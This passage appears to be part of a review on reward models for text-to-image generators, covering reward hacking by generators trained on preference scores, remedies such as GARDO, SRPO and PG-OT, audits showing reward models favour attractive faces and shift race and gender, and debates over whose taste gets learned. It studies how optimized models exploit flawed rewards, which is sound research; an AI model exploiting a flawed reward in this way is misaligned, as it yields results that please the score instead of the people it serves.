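Ban and colleagues also entered their generators on the live leaderboard. The original FLUX.2-dev was rated 1132.8, the version trained without detectors 1190.3, and the averaged version 1202.1. On the usual scale for such ratings, the averaged version's 69-point lead over the original means it would win about 60 percent of votes between the two, which is between the two AI judges' estimates of 66 and 57 percent. The lead is nearly as large as the 79 points that separate two successive versions of Microsoft's image generator, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

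The ratings have margins of error of about 13 points, so the last 12 points could be due to chance. The evidence from people therefore mainly supports the combination of votes, checklists and constraints, and we can learn little from it about the veto or the averaging.

The combined rewards raised the rating of Ideogram 4, already the highest-rated open generator, from 1204 to 1224. When trained on votes alone, it had won only 26.6 percent of Gemini's comparisons with its original version. Training also damaged the generator's ability to write text, so the team had to add a separate reward for correct lettering.

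More votes helped once the other rewards were in place. Ban and colleagues repeated the training of FLUX.2-dev using reward models trained on subsets of the votes. The generator won 53.7 percent of comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7 percent with 100,000, 61.1 percent with 500,000 and 64.2 percent with all of them. Ban and colleagues call these gains consistent, but the gains shrink quickly. The first tenfold increase in votes added 7 points, and the remaining increase of more than fiftyfold added only 3.5. This fits the steeply diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues found for text.

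Each method was trained only once, so luck could account for differences of a few points. The team also chose the best of five saved versions of each generator using Gemini's verdicts on the same 1,000 prompts that produced the reported win rates. This probably makes the rates somewhat too high. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the averaged generator won 60.1 percent instead of 66.0. Ban and colleagues attribute the drop to simpler prompts, but the way the versions were selected may also have contributed. Nobody reviewed the checklist questions by hand, either.

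A more basic limit is that the leaderboard collects the same kind of votes that trained the reward model, on the same site, for similar prompts, and perhaps from some of the same people. If Arena's users favor a glow they would tire of within a week, that glow will still raise a model's score.

### A penalty only for suspicious scores

The other remedies try to make a flawed reward model safer to train on. *GARDO* keeps the KL penalty but applies it only to pictures whose scores look suspicious. Two reward models that play no other part in training, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, also score each picture. Its suspicion value is

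$$U=w-\tfrac12(w_1+w_2),$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares it beats on the other two. A picture that beats 90 percent of the batch on the training reward but only 20 and 30 percent on the others gets 0.65. Only about the most suspicious tenth of pictures incur the penalty, so the generator can learn freely from the rest.

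GARDO also measures distance from a recent copy of the generator, which it updates at least every 100 steps. This keeps the penalty from holding back progress, but it also leaves no direct limit on how far the generator moves from the original over a long run. A third component gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from others made from the same prompt.

In the main experiment, the reward was GenEval's test of whether pictures contain the right objects. Training without a penalty raised the GenEval score from 63 to 95 percent but lowered the HPSv3 score, which was not used in training, from 9.70 to 6.73. An ordinary penalty protected the HPSv3 score but limited the GenEval score to 81 percent. With GARDO, the GenEval score reached 95 percent and the HPSv3 score was 9.27. Similarly, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive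 penalty reduced the number of white backgrounds DiffusionNFT produced while the reward stayed high.

This is good evidence for object checks, but weaker evidence for taste. GARDO trains on a preference score, HPSv2, in only one supplementary experiment, and uses automatic scores to judge the results. The method also relies on the other two reward models to detect problems, and one of them, LAION's predictor, tended to give the flawed pictures higher scores in Hong and colleagues' test.

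### Smoothing out the spikes

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* is for methods that follow the reward model's gradient. Its authors, Kim and Sim, suspected that a score is least trustworthy where a tiny change to the picture alters it a lot. They therefore replaced each picture's score with the lowest score among its close neighbors:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right).$$

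Here $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels and $\rho$ is its maximum size. Searching every neighbor would take too long, so the method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a faint texture raises a portrait's score from 2 to 8, but a barely visible change brings it back to 2, training treats the portrait as a 2. The method also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights.

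The largest improvement came with AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary training on HPSv2 lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With smoothing, PickScore rose to 21.53, and the HPSv2.1 score rose from 24.93 to 32.02. Seventeen people also compared pictures, but Kim and Sim say this study was too small for definite conclusions.

Smoothing should work best against errors that disappear when the picture changes slightly. It probably wouldn't remove a general bias toward saturated color, because a slightly paler picture scores only slightly lower. Arena's reward model training used noise and color changes for a similar purpose, but they did not prevent reward hacking.

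### Subtracting the score for unwanted words

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, tackled biases of this broader kind. They describe HPSv2 as fond of reddish tones, PickScore of purple images and ImageReward of overexposed ones. Their method, SRPO, scores the same picture twice, once with wanted words added to the prompt and once with unwanted words, and subtracts:

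$$r(x)=f(x)\cdot(C_{\text{wanted}}-C_{\text{unwanted}}),$$

where $f(x)$ is the reward model's list of numbers for the picture and the two $C$ terms are its lists for the two versions of the prompt. Suppose a reddish tint adds 2 points to a picture's score whether the prompt starts with "realistic photo" or "CG render". The subtraction removes those 2 points and leaves only what makes the picture look more like a photograph than a render.

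To test this, the researchers trained FLUX.1-dev using HPSv2.1, and trained annotators graded pictures for 500 prompts. The share of pictures rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2 to 38.9 percent. The share rated excellent overall rose from 5.3 to 29.4 percent, even though the average HPSv2.1 score did not change. DanceGRPO raised that score, but its share of excellent pictures fell to 3.7 percent. This is some of the clearest evidence that picture quality can change without the score moving in the same direction. But the annotators had learned to grade realism and detail, the qualities that SRPO was meant to improve, so other viewers might see a smaller difference.

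Someone also has to choose words that the reward model has learned well. "Painting" worked well because it was common in the reward model's training data, while "cyberpunk" was rarer and brought little improvement. The right words also depend on the prompt. Shen and colleagues wanted more realism, but Arena's detectors reject pictures for becoming too photographic when the prompt is for a storybook illustration.

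### A separate target for each prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* is based on the observation that the highest score a good picture can reach varies between prompts. A good picture of a gray pier may never score as high as a good picture of a birthday party. If training pushes both toward the same target score, the image model may be able to reach it for the pier only by exploiting flaws in the reward.

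The method, PG-OT, therefore makes 50 pictures for each prompt before training and scores them with several reward models. Suppose three pictures of the pier get scores of (8, 3), (5, 7) and (4, 6) from two reward models. The second picture beats the third on both scores. The first and second form the Pareto frontier, the set of pictures that no other picture beats on every score. Training then moves the scores of weaker pictures toward the frontier by the shortest total distance, so nobody has to decide how much each reward should count.

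PG-OT also discards reward models that produce visual flaws. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares new pictures with descriptions of how each reward model tends to go wrong. At step 200, it detected the oversaturation and vertical stripes typical of HPS, so PG-OT removed HPS and returned the generator to its state at step 100. At step 600, PG-OT removed CLIP because of pixelated textures. That left two reward models, both from an earlier paper with the same lead author.

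Ten annotators then compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT's pictures to the untrained generator's 76 percent of the time, and to those produced by training on a weighted sum of the same four rewards 80 percent of the time. They preferred PG-OT's pictures to those produced by training on just one of the two surviving reward models only 61 percent of the time, so part of the benefit probably came from choosing a good reward model.

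### Who has to notice the failure first?

The veto works only after someone has looked at failures and described them well enough for a detector to find them. The same is true of ArtifactReward, which checks for unrealistic artifacts, and of the part of PG-OT that removes reward models. SRPO needs someone to say which quality is missing. These methods can be precise, and human ratings support SRPO and PG-OT well, but they don't protect against a failure that nobody has described.

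Checklists require less foresight because their questions come from the prompt. A question about skulls could help without anyone first discovering that FLUX.2-dev would leave them out. But a checklist can't cover grace or balance unless someone puts those qualities into words.

GARDO, smoothing and PG-OT's separate targets don't need a description of the failure, but GARDO needs other reward models to disagree, smoothing needs the score to drop after a tiny change, and the separate targets need several reward models that don't share the same mistake. All three could fail to prevent a warm glow that every reward model scores highly and that can be increased gradually. The evidence that people prefer the results is also weaker for GARDO and smoothing than for SRPO.

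This is a particular problem for tacit preferences, because people may see that pictures have become worse before they can say how. A developer can still test saved versions on new raters and go back to an earlier one, but this doesn't show which reward caused the decline. PG-OT's developers couldn't identify it from statistics either, because when HPS began to spoil the pictures at step 200, one measure of change jumped for all four reward models at once. Methods that extract written rules from votes, as *AutoRubric-T2I* does from 256 pairs, might help people describe what they noticed.

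## How can a reward model for taste be audited?

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on votes they held back from training. But a model can predict votes well by learning a bias that the voters share. Suppose people see two photographs of faces, equal in technical quality, and have to pick the technically better one. If they pick the more attractive person 70 percent of the time, a reward model that always scores the more attractive person higher will match about 70 percent of new votes. A model that measures only technical quality will match about half. The accuracy test therefore favors the model that learned the voters' bias.

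An audit gets around this by choosing or altering pictures in a known way and checking how the scores change. The audit of LAION's predictor used museum collections, where a painting and a photographed statue differ in many ways at once. A later audit had more control because it altered faces one attribute at a time. It also tested whether people share the models' bias.

### People rank attractive faces higher

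*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) analyzes rankings by 47 people, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

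The main analysis compares only the two real photographs in each set, since their technical quality should be similar. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the photograph of the person they found more attractive, both when ranking by quality (p = 0.0018) and when ranking by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). It is clearly a mistake only in the quality rankings, because someone asked for an aesthetic preference can reasonably prefer a picture of a beautiful person.

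These p-values show that the tendency is unlikely to be chance, but not how large it is, and 47 people is a small sample. The order of the tasks is a more serious problem. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have found a face more attractive because they had just put it first. Other experiments have found that people come to like what they believe they chose. Having one group rank the pictures and another rate the faces would solve this. Photographs of attractive people may also have better lighting. None of the real photographs carried a "blurry" label, but that doesn't rule out subtler differences.

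Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard contest between real photographs and generated faces. They picked pairs in which the real face was less attractive, with average ratings of 34 for real faces and 68 for generated ones. Both sides started with 1500 points. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. When the researchers picked pairs in which the real face was more attractive, the real faces led by only 12 points.

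The 124-point gap is nearly twice what FLUX.2-dev gained on Arena from training on combined rewards, but it doesn't measure how far any real leaderboard is off. Real leaderboards include many prompts without faces, and no generator always produces the more attractive face. The two simulations were also uneven, with a difference in attractiveness of 34 points in one and only 10 in the other. Asking about quality instead of aesthetic preference reduced the larger gap only from 131 to 117 points, so better wording would probably help but not solve the problem.

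### Forty attributes, one at a time

To test the reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 photographs of faces with a diffusion autoencoder, a model that can re-create a photograph with one attribute strengthened or weakened. They made four edits of random strength to each photograph for each of 40 attributes, such as pale skin or a double chin, producing 16,000 pictures. Each reward model scored every picture, with "a photo of a face" as the prompt if it needed one. The researchers then measured how closely the scores followed the strength of the edits. The table includes MPS, another reward model trained on human preferences, and two models not trained on preferences between generated images.

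| Model | Strongest correlation | Second strongest | Rank of "attractive" among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | attractive, 0.68 | chubby, −0.58 | 1st |
| PickScore | attractive, 0.64 | young, 0.56 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | attractive, 0.52 | oval face, 0.47 | 1st |
| MPS | attractive, 0.49 | pointy nose, 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | narrow eyes, −0.39 | wearing necklace, −0.34 | 4th (0.30) |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | blond hair, 0.37 | pointy nose, 0.35 | below 5th |
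| CLIP | heavy makeup, −0.33 | bushy eyebrows, 0.33 | below 5th |

Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for four of the five preference models. Several started from CLIP, which doesn't show this pattern, so the bias probably came from the preference training. When a language model wrote a separate caption for each picture, the correlation with attractiveness usually shrank, but it disappeared only for ImageReward.

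ImageReward's bias may be weaker because its annotators' instructions emphasized fidelity and the match to the prompt. Yet it was the least accurate preference model on three of the four sets of votes in Ma and colleagues' comparison, so accuracy is a poor substitute for an audit.

However, "attractive" covers more than one attribute. Annotators applied it as a yes-or-no label to photographs of faces, and editing a face toward it may also make the face younger or slimmer. Scores rose with those changes too, so the test can't separate the effect of beauty from that of youth. The edits may also affect picture quality, for example if the autoencoder draws conventionally attractive faces more cleanly.

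To rule out editing flaws as an explanation, Mannering and colleagues also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in scores. In a regression on all 40 attributes, attractiveness was by far the strongest predictor of the score.

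### Asking for an unattractive face

The researchers next used ReNO, which searches for starting noise that raises a score, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They measured the results with a separate model that predicts attractiveness from 0 to 1. Pictures from the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt well at first, averaging 0.15, but averaged 0.87 after 20 steps of raising the HPSv2.1 score. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, yet its score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the pictures moved away from the prompt.

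The predictor learned from people's ratings of real faces and agreed with one set of yes-or-no labels 81 percent of the time. It makes mistakes and reflects the taste of the people who supplied the labels. But ReNO was raising the HPSv2.1 score, not the predictor's, so it probably did not produce pictures that merely exploit the predictor's errors. A change from 0.15 to 0.87 is also too large for ordinary errors to explain.

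In a smaller test with 300 pictures, a classifier labeled 61 faces as male before optimization and female afterwards, and 3 the other way around. Nearly all changes in apparent age made the face look younger. The classifier labeled every face as white before and after, so this test couldn't show whether optimization changes apparent race.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to optimize pictures for reward models, with prompts that left race and gender open. After they optimized for ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labeled more than 80 percent of the pictures that had shown Black people as white. Optimizing for ImageReward also changed more than 39 percent of the faces labeled female to male, while HPSv2.1 shifted faces from male to female. In a separate test, PickScore increased the share of sexualized pictures by 19 percentage points for women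 and 7 for men.

ImageReward had the weakest bias toward attractive faces but was one of the two worst models on race, so passing one test is little evidence that a model will pass another. Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the optimization with a reward for fine detail that was not learned from data. This control, which Mannering and colleagues' test lacked, shows how much faces change when the reward has no learned taste.

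### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues' correction adjusts a picture's score $S$ according to its predicted attractiveness $A$:

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1.$$

Suppose two equally good pictures score 8.0 and 7.2, and their predicted attractiveness is 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta_0=-1$ and $\beta_1=0$, both end up with 7.1. To choose the two constants, the researchers minimized

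$$\|S-\hat S\|^2+\lambda\,I(A;\hat S).$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

The correction's constants were set using 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tested on 9,000 others. The correlation between HPSv3's score and predicted attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, no correlation was above 0.11 after the correction.

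This is good evidence that the correction works on finished pictures, but the researchers didn't train a generator on the corrected score. The correction also doesn't separate bias from real quality. If a generator draws attractive faces better because it was trained on more of them, subtracting attractiveness removes some deserved points. The correction also makes the same adjustment for every prompt, so a developer would have to switch it off when someone asks for an attractive face. Other biases may be harder to remove. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that simple linear corrections work for some biases in language reward models but not others.

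### From votes to written principles

Single-attribute edits can only test attributes that somebody thought to edit. Researchers have also tried to use the votes to describe in words what people liked. If that succeeded completely, it would produce descriptions of preferences that nobody could state beforehand.

In constitutional AI, developers give a language model a list of written principles, called a constitution, to judge outputs by. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by looking for the short list of principles that best reproduces existing votes between pairs of answers. A language model sees one pair and the vote, and suggests principles that would explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". After doing this for many pairs, the method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model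 then applies every remaining principle to every pair. The method drops principles that rarely apply or that predict the votes badly, and ranks the rest by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones.

A language model tests the result by judging new pairs using only the top few principles. But language models can already predict what people usually like. On one set of votes about chatbot answers, GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the votes, so that the answer people had rejected won. Without principles, GPT-4o matched only 27 percent of the reversed votes, but with principles extracted from 65 of them, it matched 66 percent of new ones. In a larger test with 324 votes, the figures were 34 and 61 percent.

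The principles were informative, since GPT-4o had to give different judgments than it usually would to follow them. But they only helped a sufficiently capable model, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

Findeis and colleagues caution that different lists of principles may fit the votes equally well, and that a principle that fits may not be one that any voter used. For example, some lists included a preference for wordy or redundant answers. Few voters would have endorsed that principle, and voters may have been responding to something that longer answers usually contain.

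### Finding features before looking at the votes

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first identify how the two answers in each pair differ, before considering which one won. They use an existing model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, then subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, which is a small network that has to rebuild its input from only a few active numbers. The network has 32 of these numbers, called features, and uses about four per pair. Because so few can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognizable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.

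A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference that most clearly separates the two answers. A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those judgments match its values. Only then do they use the votes, by fitting

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma\ell),$$

where $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in length and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A large $\beta$ means that the feature predicts votes even between answers of the same length.

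Across seven datasets of votes on text, the features achieved on average 67 percent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. They also revealed preferences that the principle-based method missed. On Arena's chatbot leaderboard, an answer that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, even though many of those requests were harmful. The researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. It scored 46 percent on a safety test, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the original votes and 25 percent for chance.

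In a direct comparison, 43 of the top 50 features from Movva and colleagues' method were statistically significant predictors of the votes, versus 28 of 50 principles from inverse constitutional AI. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* also found that sparse autoencoders gave more interpretable features than the alternatives on AI judges' verdicts.

An accurate description can still be misleading. In another dataset, mentioning sustainability made an answer 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the voters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these votes might still learn to penalize the topic where it is relevant.

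The 67 percent figure also overstates how much the feature descriptions explain, because the prediction uses the features' exact numerical values, which a short description captures only partly. In 60 percent of pairs, a voter's written reason matched at least one active feature, compared with 33 percent for inactive features picked at random. This agreement makes the descriptions more plausible but doesn't prove them right, because people's explanations can be plausible and wrong in the same ways.

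### A rubric for pictures

*AutoRubric-T2I* extracts written rules from votes on images. A language model that accepts images receives two pictures and the result of the vote, explains why people preferred the winner, and turns the explanation into general rules. Because the model gets the result before explaining it, it can always produce a plausible reason, so the method has to test the rules against the votes.

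For each picture and rule, a judge model gives the probability $p_j$ that the picture satisfies the rule. The picture's score is a weighted sum, $s=\sum_jw_jp_j$. The method chooses the weights by minimizing

$$\lambda\sum_j|w_j|-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(s_i^{\text{winner}}-s_i^{\text{loser}}\big).$$

The first term penalizes every weight, so redundant rules end up with a weight of zero. The second is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The method then writes new rules to explain the pairs it still ranks wrongly, and repeats this for ten rounds. It needs only 256 pairs of pictures.

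With a small judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, the rubric predicted 63.9 percent of new votes from HPSv3's data. HPSv3 predicted 74.0 percent, but it was trained on about 1.5 million pairs. Using the stronger Gemini 3 Flash as the judge raised the rubric's accuracy to 70.0 percent. Gemini reached 65.6 percent when it compared the pictures without a rubric, so the written rules account for only part of the result. Nobody appears to have tried reversed votes here, which would show how much the rules add to the judge's existing preferences.

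The rules are still informative. For HPSv3's votes, one of the small judge's rules favors composition and atmosphere over literal accuracy when the picture looks much better. It has a weight of 0.76, while a rule against leaving out requested objects for the sake of a pretty scene has a weight of only 0.02. These weights fit the instructions given to HPSv2's raters, whose votes are part of HPSv3's data.

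But the lists also change with the judge. For the same collection of votes, the small judge's top rule was about sophisticated lighting, while a larger Qwen judge's was about detailed textures. For Pick-a-Pic's votes, the larger judge's top rule was about the brushed steel of a DeLorean car, probably because of a few of the 256 pairs. A developer who read only one of these lists could easily mistake it for the reasons people voted as they did.

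The rubric's form is also restrictive because all the weights are positive. Satisfying a rule can never count against a picture, whereas pale color can in Sibley's example. A rule like "the lighting is sophisticated" can avoid this problem, but then the judge needs taste to apply it.

### What the unexplained votes mean

The votes that a written rubric fails to predict may not all reflect tacit taste. The small judge's rubric wrongly predicted 36 percent of HPSv3's test votes, and HPSv3 itself wrongly predicted 26 percent. Many of the votes that both got wrong may come from carelessness or disagreement, which no account of a shared taste could predict.

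That leaves a gap of 10 percentage points between the rubric and the reward model. Some of the gap may reflect tacit preferences, but a stronger judge reduced it to 4 points, so a rubric could capture most of it. The rubric was also based on far fewer votes than the reward model. In Movva and colleagues' method, some accuracy is lost before any features are described. The lists of numbers the method starts from predict votes less well than the reward model does, and reducing them to 32 features loses more accuracy.

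An explanation in words can match a reward model's votes and still be wrong about what drives them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of language reward models by editing the answers. If an explanation claims that concrete examples raise the score, then adding examples to the losing answer should raise its score, and removing them from the winning answer should lower it. Only 35 to 38 percent of the explanations that GPT-4o wrote passed both tests. An explainer trained on the results of such tests reached 38 to 48 percent, so most explanations still failed. Some may have failed because the edit was clumsy, so the true share of correct explanations may be higher.

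People's taste can partly be put into words after they have voted. Those words are best treated as suggestions for what to test next.

### An audit a team could run

Each study so far covers part of an audit. The sequence below combines them, but it is not an established procedure. It starts with the steps that need fewer resources because their results suggest what to look for in the later ones.

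1. Trace the origin of the data. The team should find out who voted, what instructions they had, how many people judged each pair and whether anyone filtered the votes. It can also extract features or principles from the votes to get a list of suspected biases. This step can't show what the reward model actually learned. It also can't reveal a preference about something that never differed within a pair.

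2. Score labeled collections, such as museum images by department or faces with several independent ratings. This is quick and can expose large differences in scores, but it can't identify their cause.

3. Edit one attribute at a time. The team should both add and remove each suspected attribute, and run the same edits on the model that the reward model started from. People should check that the edits changed nothing else. Even a careful version of this test will miss attributes that nobody suspected, as well as attributes that matter only in combination.

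4. Test known defects with pairs of clean and flawed pictures, as Hong and colleagues did with visual artifacts. People can verify the right answer, so this is the easiest step to interpret. It doesn't detect new kinds of defects, and a model that passes may still have poor taste when both pictures are free of them.

5. Use prompts that conflict with beauty. The team could ask for a dull gray pier or a badly lit kitchen, and check whether a picture that fits the prompt gets a higher score than a prettier one that doesn't. A failure has two possible causes, because the reward model may have misread the prompt or let beauty outweigh it. Equally difficult prompts with no such conflict can help to separate them. These prompts won't show which of two pictures is better when both fit.

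6. Optimize against the model and have people inspect the results. ReNO is convenient because it needs no training, but a team that plans to train a generator should also try a short training run. It should include a control reward with no learned taste and save pictures from several stages. The inspectors should be fresh raters who see many pictures at once, don't know which reward produced them, and vote before giving reasons.

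Only the last step can reveal a failure nobody had thought of, and the team can turn any failure it finds into a new edit or defect pair for the next audit. But this step covers only the prompts, generators and optimization methods the team tried. The inspectors will also miss errors they share with the original voters, such as mistaking an attractive face for a better picture.

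## Whose taste does a reward model learn, and can it learn one person's?

Suppose raters score three portraits from 1 to 10. Half give the austere one (A) a 10 and the lush one (B) a 2, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone gives the third (C), a pleasant compromise, a 7. A and B each average 6, so C has the highest average even though it is nobody's first choice.

If the raters vote on pairs instead, every pair splits evenly and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three portraits the same score. But C scores higher when there are more tastes. Suppose each of ten equal groups gives its own favorite style a 10, every other group's favorite a 2, and C a 7. C now beats each of those styles in 90 percent of votes, so its score is 2.2 points higher. A generator trained hard to maximize those scores would produce C for everyone.

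C is probably the right picture for a waiting room, where everyone sees the same one. A generator makes a new picture for each user, so no single picture has to suit everyone. In the example with two groups, one vote between A and B shows which group a person belongs to. Even if that vote is wrong one time in ten, giving people the kind of portrait they chose leads to an average rating of 9.2, compared with 7 for C.

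### Krea's case for an opinionated generator

In 2025 Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, argued for training a generator on one particular taste. In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings. A generator trained on either user's judgments could suit that user, but one trained on a mix of both would please neither. Krea accepted that judgments from more people help where there is a right answer, as with spelling or anatomy.

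Krea built the generator, FLUX.1 Krea, with the German company Black Forest Labs (BFL). In BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release announcement, the company calls the generator "opinionated" and says it avoids the oversaturated look of many AI images. As evidence of quality, BFL reports that it outperformed earlier open generators in human preference assessments. If those assessments pooled many people's votes, as they usually do, they show that Krea's taste is popular, but not that the generator serves people with unusual tastes.

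Krea wanted its next generator to produce a wide range of styles. In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that aesthetic scores are a poor way to choose training images. A scorer may reject a photograph that is deliberately blurry. They also think an ugly picture can be useful if its caption describes it accurately, because a generator that has learned what ugliness looks like can avoid it on request. They therefore used quality scores only to remove extremely poor images, never to show the generator high-scoring images more often. They excluded all AI-generated images because they found that even a small share of them biased the results.

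The later stages of training do favor a particular taste. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on a small set of images they had hand-picked for beauty. They then trained it on preference pairs, which were mostly synthetic at first and later came from people at Krea who knew the generator's quirks. During this stage, the generator became less likely to make both the rejected images and the preferred ones, which DPO's formula allows. The pictures developed fine-grained flaws, and the team added a term to the loss to reduce the effect. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward model for beauty and separate rewards for following the prompt, writing text correctly and avoiding malformed bodies.

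Krea still used a shared score for taste, but it kept that score out of most of the choice of training images and relied partly on its own staff's judgments. This is a sensible way to preserve variety, but the evidence that it works is limited. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 is among the top ten generators on a public leaderboard, but the leaderboard measures popularity. Krea also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells access to Krea 2 and advertises it as the "most aesthetic open-source image model available".

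### Asking for a picture that most people would dislike

A generator with a popular default is less of a problem if people can get something else by asking. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each requested two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. Several generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

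Qwen3-VL-235B, a large language model that accepts images, judged which picture in each pair better matched the rewritten prompt. Reward models scored the same pictures against the same prompt, and the table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the picture Qwen chose. It also gives each model's AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate right from wrong answers. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. BLIP and CLIP were not trained on people's preferences.

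| Model | Agreement with the judge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

HPSv3, which predicts people's votes best, did worst here. It usually scored the prettier picture higher than the one the prompt requested, as one would expect of a model whose builders discarded many of the pairs that raters disagreed on.

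Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training biases the models, since BLIP and CLIP can handle the same prompts. But Su and colleagues found that training on votes also weakens a model's ability to recognize what a picture shows, which could instead explain why HPSv2.1 did little better than guessing. It can't fully explain HPSv3's results, because a model that merely failed to interpret the prompt would be right about half the time, and HPSv3 was right much less often.

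### Sad faces and blurry photographs

The researchers next generated images of happy people and edited only the emotion, changing it to anger, fear or sadness. Then they gave each reward model a prompt describing the negative emotion and checked whether it scored the matching face above the happy one. HPSv3 did so for 19 percent of the angry faces, 32 percent of the fearful ones and 44 percent of the sad ones. The corresponding figures were 96, 79 and 95 percent for BLIP and 55, 49 and 77 percent for ImageReward.

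Generators can pick up the same bias. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts, inserted one of four emotions into each, and used BLIP to rate from 0 to 1 how well the resulting face showed that emotion. The ordinary FLUX generator scored about 0.5 for every emotion. A version trained with Xue and colleagues' DanceGRPO method on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores got 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger and 0.36 for sadness. For about 64 percent of the 300 unconventional prompts, that version's picture was no better a match than its ordinary picture.

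FLUX.1 Krea followed unconventional prompts better than the other FLUX versions, which gives Krea's argument some support. However, its success may come from starting with an earlier version of FLUX that had less preference training, rather than from Krea's choice of taste. Preference training didn't always do measurable harm, since a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore succeeded about as often as the original.

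To test real pictures, the team searched the AVA contest photographs for deliberate blur, film grain, harsh exposure and similar effects, and kept 2,928. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one with the effect and one without. The researchers generated a clean picture from the caption without the effect, then had HPSv3 score both pictures against the caption with it. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale from about 0 to 15, even though the caption asked for the effect. The gap was 13.2 points for pictures that imitated worn or faulty film.

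One weakness of this test is that the generated picture comes from a caption, so it may match the caption's description of the scene more literally than a photograph does. Scoring ordinary clean photographs against generated pictures would show how much of the gap this closer match explains. It probably doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger for film effects than on average.

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings, which averaged 5.86. That average would place tenth of twelve on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score 10 to 15.

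### Is a popular default a fair choice?

Guo and colleagues argue that only one of these qualities, lack of clarity, looks like a technical flaw, and that photographers use even blur on purpose. To a developer who might say that a default should please most people, they answer that the majority wouldn't have to give anything up, because a few generators, including Google's Nano Banana, make conventional and unconventional pictures equally well.

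They also worry about what they call reversed alignment, where people may start to believe their own taste was wrong because a generator keeps replacing the pictures they asked for with prettier ones.

The reply about defaults is reasonable for someone who types only "a foggy harbor". It doesn't cover the cases in this study, where the prompts specified the desired result. A smiling face isn't a default when someone has asked for an angry one. Reversed alignment is more speculative, because the study didn't measure how users' tastes changed.

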